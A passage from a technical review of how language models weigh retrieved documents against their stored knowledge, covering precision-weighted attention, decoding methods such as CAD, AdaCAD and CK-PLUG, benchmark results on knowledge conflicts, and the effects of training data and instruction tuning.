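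To find where this preference enters, the researchers asked the model to guess the answer before it had seen any coded word, which gave a ranking of answers based on the prior alone. They then compared this ranking with each layer's scores on real problems. Most layers matched the ranking on nearly every problem or almost none, so the prior seems to be concentrated in certain layers.

They then tried several ways to reduce its influence. The other two tasks were forming acronyms and counting repeated letters, where the model favoured multiples of ten. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

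| Method | Counting | Decoding | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| Prompt says not to rely on prior knowledge | 49.2 | 34.5 | 46.3 |
| Further training of the whole model | 37.5 | 99.2 | 97.5 |
| Further training of the best single layer | 72.3 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| Context direction from Minder and colleagues | 9.5 | – | 3.9 |

None of the test answers appeared in the training examples, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising them. Training also helped much less on multiplication and on writing out a given number of letters, where every correct answer is rare and a preference for common answers can't mislead the model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model already had the information it needed and that the prior pulled it away from the right answer. The word "infield" is a good example. However, the 2,000 to 8,000 training examples may also have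 taught the model some new skill.

Pushing the model towards its context lowered its scores on counting and acronyms. If a single weight controlled everything we call the prior, turning it down should have helped here too. The comparison isn't perfect, because these tasks require the model to work out an answer, while the direction used to push the model works best for copying. Still, a preference for common words and a stored fact about Poland seem to be controlled separately.

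### Is attention a form of precision?

Some theories in neuroscience treat attention as precision. On this view, attending to a signal means treating it as more reliable, so its prediction errors count for more. *Kalman Linear Attention* (Shaj, Barker and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to work on predictive coding, including a 2010 paper by Feldman and Friston. Transformers also use a mechanism called attention, but the shared name is not evidence that they weight information by precision.

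The mathematics gives this idea some support. An attention head computes a query q for the current token, which represents what the head is looking for, and a key k for each token it can look at. The weight on token i is

weight of token i = exp(q·k_i / T) / sum over all tokens j of exp(q·k_j / T)

T is called the temperature. Suppose the query is a copy of one token's key with Gaussian noise of variance σ², all keys have the same length, and every token is equally likely beforehand. Bayes' rule then gives exactly this formula for the probability that token i is the one whose key was copied. Here T equals σ², so the inverse of the temperature is a precision.

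If two tokens have q·k values of 2 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them attention weights of 88% and 12%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 gives 98% and 2%, and raising it to 2 gives 73% and 27%. Lowering a head's temperature is therefore like increasing the precision of its query.

But this precision concerns which token matches the query, not whether the text is true. A head may identify "London" with near certainty as the city named after "The capital of Poland is", even though that statement is false.

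The weights also have to add up to 100% across the tokens in the text. If a head gives "London" 90%, the other 10% goes to other words in the prompt, not to "Warsaw", which isn't there. The text would receive 100% of the attention even if every sentence in it were false. The weights alone therefore can't show how much the model relies on the text compared with its memory.

Stored knowledge reaches the end of the prompt partly through attention to "Poland", so a head that attended less to "Poland" and more to "London" might indirectly shift the balance from memory toward context. However, *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* found that stored and contextual knowledge travel through different heads, and that competition for attention occurs only within each kind. A head's influence also depends on what it writes into the stream, as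 well as where it attends.

Users can often set another temperature, which applies to the model's final scores and divides the log-odds between any two answers by the same number. If "London" leads "Warsaw" by 2 in log-odds, it has 88% of the probability the two answers share. A temperature of 2 reduces this to 73%, but no temperature can make "Warsaw" the more probable answer. The setting changes how confident the output is, not the balance between memory and context. Decoding methods that compare the model's scores with and without the document can change that balance.

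### What an explicit precision looks like

Shaj and colleagues built a layer that does track uncertainty. It uses the Kalman filter, a method from 1960 for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. Instead of looking back at every earlier token, the layer keeps a running estimate together with its precision. Each new token supplies a value and a precision of its own. For a single number, and leaving out some scaling factors, the update is

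carried-over precision = old precision / (1 + drift × old precision)

new precision = carried-over precision + token's precision

new estimate = old estimate + (token's precision / new precision) × (token's value − old estimate)

Drift is how much change in the quantity the layer allows for between tokens. With no drift, the calculation is the same as in the thermometer example, where the estimate moved from 20 to 21. With a drift of 0.25, the old precision falls from 4 to 2 before the reading arrives, and the estimate moves to about 21.7. A layer that allows for more change gives less weight to its old estimate, as a person who expects the world to be volatile should.

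Ordinary attention keeps no such running precision. When Shaj and colleagues removed the drift from the new layer, precision could grow without limit and the layer became overconfident. Its accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on a task of copying selected tokens and by 12 on a task of compressing a text. In a small language model with 180 million parameters, replacing only the last attention layer with the new kind raised the average score on eight commonsense tests from 42.2% to 45.0%. But a model built entirely from the new layers scored 22% on LAMBADA, a test that rewards exact copying, compared with 29% for an ordinary transformer.

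Even this design wouldn't settle a conflict with stored knowledge. It attaches precision to a running summary of the text, but not to the model's facts about Poland, which are in its weights. The network learns how much precision to give each token by learning to predict text, and Shaj and colleagues don't claim that the resulting uncertainty is calibrated. Each layer also passes its estimates to the next without their precisions.

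Some language models contain many specialised subnetworks, called experts, and a router that normally chooses the ones that best match the input. In *Affinity Is Not Enough*, Wong (2026) also measured each expert's reliability in a small experiment with four experts. Wong tracked each expert's recent errors and used the inverse of the average squared error as its precision. The most reliable expert ended up with a precision of 13.5 and the least reliable with 0.43.

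When these two experts swapped noise levels, the new router detected the change within 20 steps and adjusted within 100, while the ordinary router did not recover. The new router could do this because it received each expert's error after every step. A language model that reads a web page usually gets no such feedback about the page.

### The search for a reliability estimate

The best candidate on the memory side comes from *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), which found features in a small Gemma model that respond to whether the model recognises a name. These features influence the heads that retrieve facts, which attend more to names the model recognises. If recognition strengthens recall, this could help explain why false documents have less influence on questions about famous subjects. The features would then act somewhat like a precision weight on stored knowledge. But a model may recognise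 a film without knowing who directed it, and the features carry no information about the document. A direct test would be to strengthen the features when a document contradicts the model's memory and see whether the model gives the false answer less often.

Zhang and colleagues mention two other mechanisms that earlier work has linked to uncertainty. One involves entropy neurons, and the other pushes the answer towards common words. Falling back on what is common when evidence is weak is good Bayesian practice, but the prior here is word frequency, which does not help to decide whether a particular document is right.

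No component found so far behaves as an estimate of a document's reliability. The direction that Minder and colleagues found switches the model between memory and context, and the probe of Zhao and colleagues detects that the two disagree. These methods might miss a reliability estimate that exists in another form, for example spread over many heads. Researchers have done this work on small open models, and outsiders can't examine the strongest commercial ones. When a model writes down how reliable a source is, as in the urn game, the network only has to read that estimate from the text.

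Researchers could test whether the control direction carries something like precision by giving a model documents from sources that are right 60%, 80% or 99% of the time, without telling it which source to use, and measuring the value along the direction. With two possible answers, a document from these sources should add 0.41, 1.39 or 4.60, respectively, to the log-odds of the answer it supports. The direction would carry something like precision if the value rose in step with these numbers and setting it by hand shifted the model's answers by matching amounts. If the value instead jumped between two levels, the direction would be only a switch.

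## Why does no fixed weight on the context work?

Minder and colleagues could manually shift a model towards its memory or its context, but someone would still have to decide how far. A setting that makes a model answer "Spain" after it reads the match report may also make it answer "London" after it reads the false sentence. Several methods set this balance with explicit formulas at the last step, when the model turns its scores into an answer, so we can work out when each method should fail.

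### Three things to calibrate

In a knowledge conflict, a model can be well or badly calibrated in its confidence in its own answer, its estimate of how reliable the context is, and how far it moves its answer in response to new evidence.

A model can have accurate confidence in its own answers and still misjudge how reliable its sources are. Suppose it is 95% sure that an answer is Warsaw, and 95% of the answers it holds with that confidence are true. If it treats every web page as 99% reliable when only 80% of pages are right, it will give up too many correct answers when pages contradict them.

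The third quantity depends on what Li and colleagues call the weight of a belief. They also consider a reader who hears a source state a coin's bias, and who thinks the source is right with probability r and otherwise tells us nothing. If the source says that the coin lands heads 75% of the time, this reader's prediction is

probability of heads = r × 0.75 + (1 − r) × 0.5

A reader who trusts the source 90% predicts heads with a probability of 72.5%, and one who trusts it completely predicts 75%. Suppose sixteen tosses then produce only four heads. By Bayes' rule, the first reader's trust in the source falls to about 0.5%, and their prediction falls to 28%. The second reader still predicts 75%, because no evidence can lower the trust of someone who is certain the source is right.

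### Amplifying the document

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, or CAD, for models that pay too little attention to a document. At each step, the model scores every possible next token twice, once with the document in the prompt and once without it. CAD then combines the scores:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the document − α × score without it

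The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and zero leaves the model unchanged. For two competing answers, the formula becomes

adjusted log-odds = log-odds before reading + (1 + α) × shift due to the document

So CAD multiplies the document's effect by a constant. Suppose that before the model reads the document, the log-odds of the document's answer are −3, a probability of about 5%. The document adds 2.5, which brings them to −0.5, or 38%, so the model keeps its old answer. With α at 1, the document adds 5 instead, which brings the log-odds to 2, or 88%, and the model switches to the document's answer.

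CAD does the same arithmetic whether the document is true or false. It therefore corrects an error when it replaces "Argentina" with the answer in the match report, but creates one when it replaces "Warsaw" with the answer in the false sentence.

Shi and colleagues intended CAD for trustworthy documents. In their example, an early LLaMA model read that Argentina had won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answered "Two" when asked how many times the country had won. They tested CAD on passages in which Longpre and colleagues had swapped names, where a model gets credit for repeating the swapped name. CAD raised LLaMA-30B's score from 9.6% to 37.7%, which means the model followed the passages more often. The same result would count as a loss if the test rewarded true answers.

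Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, measured both sides of this trade. They put CAD and several related methods on one scale:

log-odds = (1 − τ) × log-odds without the document + τ × log-odds with it

At τ = 0 the model answers from memory alone, at τ = 1 it answers normally, and τ = 2 is CAD with α = 1. Raising τ from 0 to 0.75 raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 2% to 71% on questions where only the document was right, but lowered it from 92% to 18% on questions where only the model's memory was right. Above τ = 1, the model answered almost none of the latter questions correctly.

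The models resisted false documents poorly even under normal decoding. When a passage named Lyon as the capital of France, the four models described all answered "Lyon" without any amplification of the context. Stronger amplification also damaged the generated text. Qwen2.5-7B shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland", and Llama 3 8B kept copying from the passage after it had given the right answer.

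### Letting the disagreement set the weight

CAD can lower accuracy even when the document is right. In *AdaCAD*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) rewrote passages to agree with the answers Llama 3 70B already gave. CAD still lowered the model's accuracy by 24 percentage points, with the passage's answer counted as correct.

| Decoding method | Passage contradicts the model | Passage agrees with the model |
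|---|---|---|
| Normal | 51.6% | 88.2% |
| CAD | 79.6% | 64.0% |
| AdaCAD | 62.8% | 86.4% |

AdaCAD replaces the fixed α with a measure of how much the document changes the model's predictions. The measure uses entropy, which rises as the probability spreads over more answers:

entropy of p = −Σ p × log p

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions with and without the document is the entropy of their average minus the average of their entropies. With natural logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 0.69 for predictions that share no answer. AdaCAD recomputes this divergence for every token and uses it as the weight α. The highest weight within an answer averaged 0.45 for contradicting passages and 0.28 for agreeing ones. Across several models and question sets, AdaCAD was 14.2 points more accurate than CAD and 2.4 points more accurate than normal decoding.

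These tests also rewarded the document's answer, so they don't show what happens when the document is wrong. Consider two invented cases with two possible answers each:

| Document | Answer without it | Answer with it | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sentence about Poland | 99% Warsaw | 70% London | 0.32 |
| Report of the final | 70% Argentina | 99% Spain | 0.32 |

We want the model to resist the sentence about Poland and accept the match report. But the divergence is the same for both, because swapping the two sets of predictions doesn't change it, so AdaCAD would amplify both documents equally.

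*Parameters vs. Context* (2025) describes CK-PLUG, which compares the entropies instead. If the document makes the model more certain, CK-PLUG leaves the answer alone. If it makes the model less certain, CK-PLUG treats this as a sign of conflict and recombines the two sources:

adjusted log-odds = α × log-odds without the document + (1 − α) × shift due to the document

Here a larger α favours memory, the reverse of its role in CAD. The user can choose α or let CK-PLUG calculate it:

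α = entropy with the document / (entropy without it + entropy with it)

In the Polish case, entropy rises from 0.06 to 0.61, so α is about 0.92 and the answer becomes "Warsaw". In the football case, entropy falls, so the answer stays "Spain". CK-PLUG gets both right because the mistaken source happens to make the model's prediction less certain. If the model had assigned 95% probability to Warsaw before reading and 95% to London afterwards, the entropy would not have changed and the answer would have stayed "London".

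Setting α by hand varied how often Llama 3 8B answered from memory rather than from an altered passage, between 9.9% and 71.9% of the time. The automatic version brought smaller benefits. It raised the same model's accuracy on one set of ordinary questions with retrieved documents from 45.2% to 46.5%.

Jiang and colleagues use a similar signal. Their method amplifies the document's influence if the model's top answer is more probable with the document than without it, and otherwise moves back towards the model's memory. On questions where the model's memory was right and the document was wrong, this raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 4.5% to 33%. Three other models reached 16% to 23%. Certainty evidently helps identify which source to follow, but most of these answers were still wrong. It is also a poor guide when a model is overconfident, as Llama 3 was in ClashEval.

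Researchers can also use examples to learn when to favor the context over the model's prior knowledge. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) builds a score from Jensen–Shannon divergences and compares it with a threshold chosen on separate validation data. The threshold is slightly negative, and a divergence can't be negative, so the score must be a signed combination of divergences.

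### Straight lines under a curve

Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that better tuning can't make a fixed rule work. Their scoring gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. An answer with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so it is worth giving only if p is above one half.

Suppose a model's memory is right 70% of the time, regardless of what the documents contain, and that the memory and the documents never give the same wrong answer. The table shows the average score, multiplied by 100, of three simple rules as the share of correct documents varies.

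| Rule | 20% right | 70% right | 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the document | −60 | 40 | 80 |
| Always follow memory | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Answer only if they agree | 14 | 49 | 63 |

Each rule scores best in one column. Someone who knew what share of the documents were correct could switch between the rules and always get the best score.

The general proof takes two steps. A fixed rule has some average score on right documents and some average score on wrong ones. If only the mixture changes, its overall score is the weighted average of the two:

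score = share right × score on right documents + share wrong × score on wrong documents

A fixed rule's score is a straight line when plotted against the share of right documents. The best attainable score at each share is the height of the highest line there. These best scores form the upper edge of the set of lines, which is convex, meaning it can bend upwards but never downwards. A fixed rule can touch this edge, but it falls below it wherever another rule does better.

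This holds for sophisticated rules too. AdaCAD changes its weight at every token, but it is still fixed in this sense because it doesn't account for how often documents are right where people use it. CK-PLUG with its automatic α and the method of Jiang and colleagues are fixed in the same way.

However, the proof doesn't show how much a fixed rule loses. If the evidence about each document were good enough to settle every conflict, one rule would be best at every share of right documents, and the curve would be a straight line. The proof also assumes that right documents look the same everywhere and that wrong ones do too. A switch from careless errors to skilful forgeries would break that assumption even if the share of right documents stayed the same.

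### Why a divergence can't pick a side

The second proof starts from Bayes' rule. In a conflict, at most one source is right, and

log-odds that it is the document rather than the model = prior log-odds + log [P(evidence if the document is right) / P(evidence if the model is right)]

Suppose the only evidence is the size of the divergence. If large divergences are just as common when the document is right as when the model is, the likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the reader has only the prior to go on.

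Suppose the document is right in 30% of conflicts and the model in 60%, and a right answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1. Following the document then scores −0.4 on average, and following the model scores +0.2. If the size of the divergence doesn't help predict which one is right, these averages are the same for small and large divergences. A rule that followed the document in the half of conflicts with the larger divergence, and the model in the rest, would average −0.1, which is worse than always following the model.

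Swapping the two sets of predictions leaves the divergence unchanged, but this symmetry doesn't guarantee that the divergence is uninformative about which side is right. Real conflicts in which the model is right need not mirror those in which the document is right, so Pham and Tran had to assume that they do and check the assumption against data. They also note that the proof doesn't cover entropy, which changes when the two sides are swapped.

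### The same question with four contexts

GRACE, the benchmark built for this check, keeps the question fixed and changes only the context, which is a set of facts from Wikidata. In the first version the facts are right, in the second the fact that leads to the answer is missing, in the third a wrong fact replaces it, and in the fourth the right and wrong facts appear together. What the model already knows is the same in all four, so any difference in its score comes from the context.

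The experiment tested thirteen methods on 675 questions with two models, Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The scores here are for Llama and equal the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The plain reader is the same model with an ordinary prompt that lets it use both the context and its own knowledge. GenRead writes its own background passage and is not given the context.

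| Method | Right | Missing | Wrong | Right and wrong together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | 55.7 | 31.7 | −19.1 | 41.8 |
| CAD | 60.3 | 35.6 | −45.5 | 14.7 |
| AdaCAD | 66.8 | 37.3 | −61.5 | 17.3 |
| CK-PLUG | 53.3 | 19.0 | −41.3 | 14.5 |
| GenRead | −6.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 |

AdaCAD was the best method when the context was right and among the worst when the context was wrong. Based on these scores, it would outperform the plain reader overall only if more than about 79% of the contexts were right.

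AdaCAD's weight didn't depend on whether the model could answer correctly by itself. For wrong contexts, the weight averaged 0.375 when the model could and 0.367 when it could not, a difference well within the range of chance. These figures are for the first token of answers that began with a name. In Qwen, the divergence was 0.169 in both groups.

Both of these groups had wrong contexts, though, so the figures don't directly compare the two cases in the proof, which are conflicts where only the model is right and conflicts where only the document is right. The divergence did carry some information about the context, since the weight was 0.069 higher on the same question when the context was wrong than when it was right. A large divergence was therefore a weak reason to trust the context less, but AdaCAD amplifies the context more when the divergence is large.

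The damage was clearest on 267 questions where the context was wrong and Llama knew the answer:

| Method | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaCAD | 69.7% | 12.7% | 17.6% |
| CAD | 47.9% | 11.2% | 40.8% |
| Plain reader | 19.9% | 12.0% | 68.2% |

Pham and Tran conclude that amplification turned refusals into wrong answers. That is probably part of the explanation, but the plain reader also had a different prompt, with an instruction to reply "INSUFFICIENT" if neither source supported an answer. A fairer comparison would run AdaCAD's prompt without the amplification. The amount of amplification also can't fully explain the wrong answers, because CAD gave fewer of them than AdaCAD even though it amplifies the context more, with a weight of 1 against AdaCAD's maximum of 0.69.

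### Notes, confidence and a stated prior

The proofs imply that a good system needs separate evidence about each source and an estimate of how often contexts are right, and Pham and Tran built one with both.

The method first has the model write down what it knows. Six times, the model sees the question and the context and, instead of answering, writes short notes that confirm, contradict or add to the facts it was given. A note that appears in all six runs probably reflects something the model knows, while one that appears once may be a guess.

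This step helps because a wrong context tends to suppress what the model knows. Given a wrong context, Qwen's plain reader correctly answered only 8.2% of the questions it could answer without context. With the notes, the figure was 67.0%.

A small network then estimates the probability that each note is true. The confidence it attaches to the note also depends on how useful the note would be:

log-odds of stated confidence = log-odds that the note is true + log (value if true / cost if false)

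The stated confidence in a note depends on its relevance to the answer as well as its probability of being true. With the researchers' settings, a note with a 50% chance of being true gets a confidence of 67% if it bears directly on the answer and 20% if it is peripheral. The model receives this confidence in words such as "I believe" or "I am not sure", and then reports the information in the context separately from its own knowledge.

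Finally, another small program, the selector, estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right. The researchers trained it on data in which a quarter of the contexts were right. If the user expects a different share, the selector adjusts every answer that came from the context:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds of the user's context prior − log-odds of 0.25

If an answer from the context has a probability of 0.60 when the context prior is 0.25, its odds are 1.5 to 1. Raising the prior to 0.75 changes the odds that the context is right from 1 to 3 into 3 to 1, a ninefold increase. The answer's odds also rise ninefold, to 13.5 to 1, or a probability of about 0.93. With a context prior of 0.10, the answer's probability would fall to 0.33, and the system would not give it because that is below one half.

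The adjustment is exact if the original probabilities are calibrated and only the share of right contexts has changed. But it doesn't change the probabilities of answers from memory. If "London" rises from 0.60 to 0.93 and "Warsaw" stays at 0.35, the two add up to 1.28, although only one of them can be the capital. Exact reasoning would also lower the probability of "Warsaw". The researchers accept this because they would rather not suppress what the model knows.

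### What the system gained

On GRACE, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen, against 29.4 for the next best method, which samples several answers and has the model choose the most consistent one. With Llama it scored 35.0, against 27.5 for the next best method, the plain reader. In mixtures of right and wrong contexts, its lead with Qwen was 26 points when a tenth of the contexts were right, 21 when half were, and between 1 and 2 when nearly all were. The researchers gave the system the true share of right contexts each time, which a real user would have to estimate.

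The notes contributed more to the score than the prior, which the paper's title emphasises. Removing the notes lowered Qwen's score by 21.7 points, to about the level of the plain reader. Giving every note the same high confidence lowered the score by 7.1 points. Setting the context prior anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5 changed the overall score by less than two points. The prior matters more when the mixture of contexts is very different from the one in training.

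The notes can also mislead. On questions about the owners and leaders of organisations, Qwen lost 16 points when the context was right, apparently because what it remembered was out of date. This is the "Argentina" error, and the remedy made it more common. Repeating the question doesn't always expose a false memory. In all six runs, the model named John Maynard Smith as Richard Dawkins's doctoral adviser instead of Niko Tinbergen.

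### Where the gains disappeared

All of these scores come from the kind of question the researchers used to develop the system. They also wrote down their predictions, then tested the frozen system once on two outside collections.

One benchmark was a version of ClashEval with 10,942 cases, 89% of which had an altered document. With Llama, the system scored −29.1, better than the plain reader (−40.2), CK-PLUG (−41.3) and AdaCAD (−50.4). GenRead scored higher, at −9.5, by ignoring the documents and declining to answer 62% of the questions. With Qwen, the system tied with the best of the other methods.

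The selector was badly calibrated on ClashEval's documents. With Llama, it gave an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time. Changing the context prior couldn't correct these probabilities. Setting it to the true share of right documents reduced calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and accuracy, only from 0.35 to 0.31, compared with about 0.05 on GRACE. The selector had learned from lists of facts, whereas ClashEval uses ordinary prose with altered numbers, dates and names.

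With Llama, the system also fell behind the plain reader once about 40% of the documents were unaltered. The researchers attribute this to a formatting fault. Llama often wrote a drug's name followed by its dose, and their program kept only the name, dropping the dose, which was the answer.

The other collection asked yes-or-no questions about housing law. Qwen got 60% of them wrong without any documents, so its notes were of little use. The system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the plain reader. Raising the prior on the context to 0.99 increased the system's score to 8.8, mostly by making it behave like the plain reader. The test with Llama was uninformative because its reader never began an answer with yes or no.

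### Which theory does the work?

Precision weighting does reveal a mistake in AdaCAD, which uses the size of the disagreement to set the weight. In the Gaussian equation, the prediction error and its weight are separate quantities. A larger error moves the estimate further, but it doesn't make the observation more reliable. In the room that someone expects to be at 20 degrees, AdaCAD's rule would give more weight to a thermometer that reads 60 than to one that reads 25, although a reading of 60 suggests that the thermometer is broken. By contrast, people in the experiment with flashes and beeps stopped combining the two signals when the signals disagreed too much.

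This resembles the standard account of how delusions begin, in which error signals get too much weight. But engineers built the fault into AdaCAD on purpose, so the resemblance is not evidence of how an ordinary language model weighs a document.

Both proofs follow from Bayes' rule and a scoring system, so we can reach these conclusions without psychiatry. A healthy reasoner who never learned how often documents were right would face the same straight lines. C. K. Chow published the rule for when to decline an answer in 1970, and statisticians were already using the adjustment for a changed prior in 2002.

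Decision theory also accounts for the harm a wrong answer would do, which precision leaves out. If a wrong answer did nine times as much harm as a right one did good, the system should answer only when it was more than 90% sure. The same beliefs, held with the same precision, could therefore call for different replies in a patient leaflet and a pub quiz.

Precision weighting makes its more distinctive predictions about the third quantity, how far the next piece of evidence should move a belief. Pham and Tran scored one answer per question, so they did not test these predictions. Their system may be right to put an answer at 0.93, but there is no evidence yet that it would revise that figure by the right amount after a second document.

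## Where does a model's trust in context come from, and can training correct it?

Decoding methods such as AdaCAD correct an answer after the model has weighed the document. Training might teach the model to weigh the document better. In the psychiatric theory, estimates of reliability can change, as patients' expectations of volatility did in the psychotherapy trial. A language model has to learn how far to trust documents mostly from its training text. That text rarely contains anything about trust, and the main stage of training only improves the model's next-token predictions.

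### Repetition, errors and rare facts

In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people to find out which features of the training text matter. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university and subject of study. During training, they repeatedly tested whether the model could recall these facts, whether it could find facts in a prompt about people it had never seen, and which answer it gave when a prompt contradicted its training.

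When each fact appeared only once in a document, the model learned to recall facts but not to use the prompt, because looking back at earlier text had never helped it predict a fact. The researchers then wrote documents with two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in shuffled order. The model now learned both skills, but when the prompt contradicted what it had learned, it followed the prompt even if it was very confident of its own answer. This made sense because the earlier paragraph had always been right in training.

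Next, the researchers replaced a small share of the facts in the first paragraphs with random ones. An error rate of 1% was enough to shift the model's preference from the prompt to its memory as training went on. Kim and colleagues suggest that errors limit how accurate copying can be, so the model relies on its memory once memory is more accurate than copying. By the log-odds sum, a reader of documents with a 1% error rate should prefer memory only when more than 99% sure of it.

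But the model also became much worse at using prompts about people it had never seen, answering only 31.5% of these questions correctly by the end of training. If it had simply learned that documents are right 99% of the time, it would have relied on them heavily for unfamiliar people. The researchers think it lost the skill through lack of use, because by then it could predict most of its training text from memory.

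In real text, a few subjects appear very often and most appear rarely. The researchers imitated this by making the most common person appear ten times as often as the tenth most common, and a hundred times as often as the hundredth. The table shows how often the model used the prompt to correctly answer questions about people it hadn't seen in training.

| Errors in first paragraphs | Everyone equally common | A few people common, most rare |
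|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

The model could not memorise the rare people well, so it still had to get facts about them from its context. When the documents contained 1% errors, it came to prefer its memory for the most common people and the prompt for the rarest. Its preference for memory also rose with its confidence, which didn't happen when the documents had no errors. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) had already found, in a classification task, that skewed data could help a network learn both in context and in its weights.

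This looks like precision weighting, since stronger beliefs are less likely to change when a document contradicts them. However, an ideal reader of the same text would almost never choose its remembered answer over the document's until it was 99% sure. If the model chose its remembered answer steadily more often as its confidence rose, it was relying on memory when its confidence was still too low.

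Kim and colleagues found a similar sequence in Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many points in training. Pythia relied more on the context early in training and more on its memory later, most strongly in the largest models. This evidence is correlational because nobody varied Pythia's training text. If the same causes apply, developers who remove repetition and errors from their training data may also remove what teaches a model to balance context and memory.

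### Why reliance on documents rises and then falls

After this first stage, developers usually train a model on examples of instructions and good responses, which is called instruction tuning. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found that this training makes a model rely more on documents only at first, although many of the examples come with one. In Llama 2 7B, context-following rose from about 30% to 60% early in tuning, then fell to around 35%, while scores on standard tests kept improving.

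The researchers found the same rise and fall in Mistral 7B and Pythia-6.9B, and with three sets of instructions. Their tests included altered biographies of real people and passages about invented world events. They also asked models to end a famous quotation with the wrong word, such as "heavy" instead of "fonder" after "Absence makes the heart grow". This last test measures how well a model follows an instruction more than how much it trusts a source.

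Context-following on questions about capitals still fell when the researchers removed training examples that mentioned countries or capitals. This suggests that learning more facts that contradicted the test documents doesn't fully explain the drop. Context-following also fell when they kept only the examples that came with a document, and even when they trained a model on SQuAD, a reading test in which every passage contains the answer.

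The fall in context-following depended on whether the model needed the document to answer. A model has to read a passage to learn that Emmy loved playing the violin, but if the passage is about Einstein, it can answer from memory. When the researchers removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could best predict without the document, context-following barely fell.

They explain this with a simplified model that has a single attention layer. Leaving out one term for the relation being asked about, the score of each possible answer is

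score = attention to document × document's support + attention to subject × memory's support

Each training example changes the attention weights roughly in proportion to the model's remaining error on that example, which is 1 minus the probability it assigns to the right answer. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Stage of training | Probability of right answer, Emmy | Probability of right answer, Einstein | Remaining errors |
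|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 70% | 0.90 and 0.30 |
| Late | 98% | 90% | 0.02 and 0.10 |

Early in training, the Emmy examples have the larger effect and increase attention to the document. Once the model can answer those, the Einstein examples have five times as much effect, and attending to Einstein's name further reduces the error on them. Goyal and colleagues proved that context-following rises and then falls in the simplified model. Llama 2's average attention to the context also rose and fell, but they don't claim this caused the change in its answers.

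Because the documents in the simplified model are never wrong, an ideal learner would trust them more as training went on, and examples where memory and document agree would give it no reason to stop. So a model can learn to underweight documents without ever having seen an unreliable one. If a model answers "Argentina" despite the match report, we can't conclude that it has learned to consider such reports unreliable.

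Kim and colleagues later compared two models before and after instruction tuning, using one of the same sets of instructions, called Tulu.

| Model | Followed context before | Followed context after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 5% | 78% |
| Olmo-7B | 39% | 72% |

These large increases could still be consistent with the inversion. Context-following could rise a great deal during instruction tuning and then lose only part of that gain, and two measurements can't show whether there was a higher peak between them. The tests also used different questions. All these models are old, and the fall may be much larger or smaller in current ones.

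### Teaching models to follow false documents

One remedy is to add training examples in which the document contradicts the model's memory and the response follows the document. Goyal and colleagues added passages with swapped names, equal to 10% of the original data, to Alpaca, another set of instructions. The model then followed the altered biographies more often but did no better on the quotations, and its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. Adding only 1% of such examples to Tulu hardly changed SQuAD accuracy, but it also brought little benefit.

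If the model had learned to trust documents more, its score on SQuAD should not have fallen, because the answer to every question is in the passage. It may have learned partly to avoid the answer it remembered, which works when the names in the passage have been swapped but fails when the passage is true.

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) uses a similar remedy, with training data in which the model's stored answers are wrong. Like CAD, this training could make a model answer "London".

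*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) instead marks the training examples whose responses depend on the context. When the same marker appears in a later prompt, the model uses the context more. This avoids a permanent shift, but someone still has to decide when to use the marker. Lee, Yoon and colleagues found in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* that training with documents also makes models store less parametric knowledge and rely on it less.

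### Comparing the document with the model's own confidence

None of these remedies teaches a model to reject a bad document. Huang, Chen and colleagues (*To Trust or Not to Trust*, 2024) aimed for what they call situated faithfulness, which means giving the right answer whether the document is right or wrong. They gave models each question twice, once with a right document and once with a wrong one. Language models wrote most of the wrong documents, but one of the six sets of questions used real Reddit posts with factual mistakes.

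The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of arguments, one for the right conclusion and one for the wrong conclusion. When the model's own answer was wrong, they gave it a correct document. They told it that the document was right and had it argue for that conclusion, then told it that the document was wrong and had it argue for that instead. When the model's own answer was right, they did the same with an incorrect document, so the better argument was the one against the document. They then used direct preference optimization to make the better argument in each pair more likely.

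The table gives accuracy averaged over the six sets. The warning, which came after the question, told models that the document might be wrong.

| Model and method | Right documents | Wrong documents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary prompt | 92% | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B, warning only | 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B, written comparison before training | 80% | 27% |
| Llama 3 8B, written comparison after training | 82% | 42% |
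| GPT-4o mini, ordinary prompt | 93% | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini, warning only | 92% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini, written comparison | 87% | 52% |

Llama answered 47% of the questions correctly without any document, so 42% with wrong documents is close to the best it could do. But with right documents, the trained method scored about 9 points lower than the ordinary prompt. On these figures, the ordinary prompt would give more correct answers overall if more than about 77% of the documents were right.

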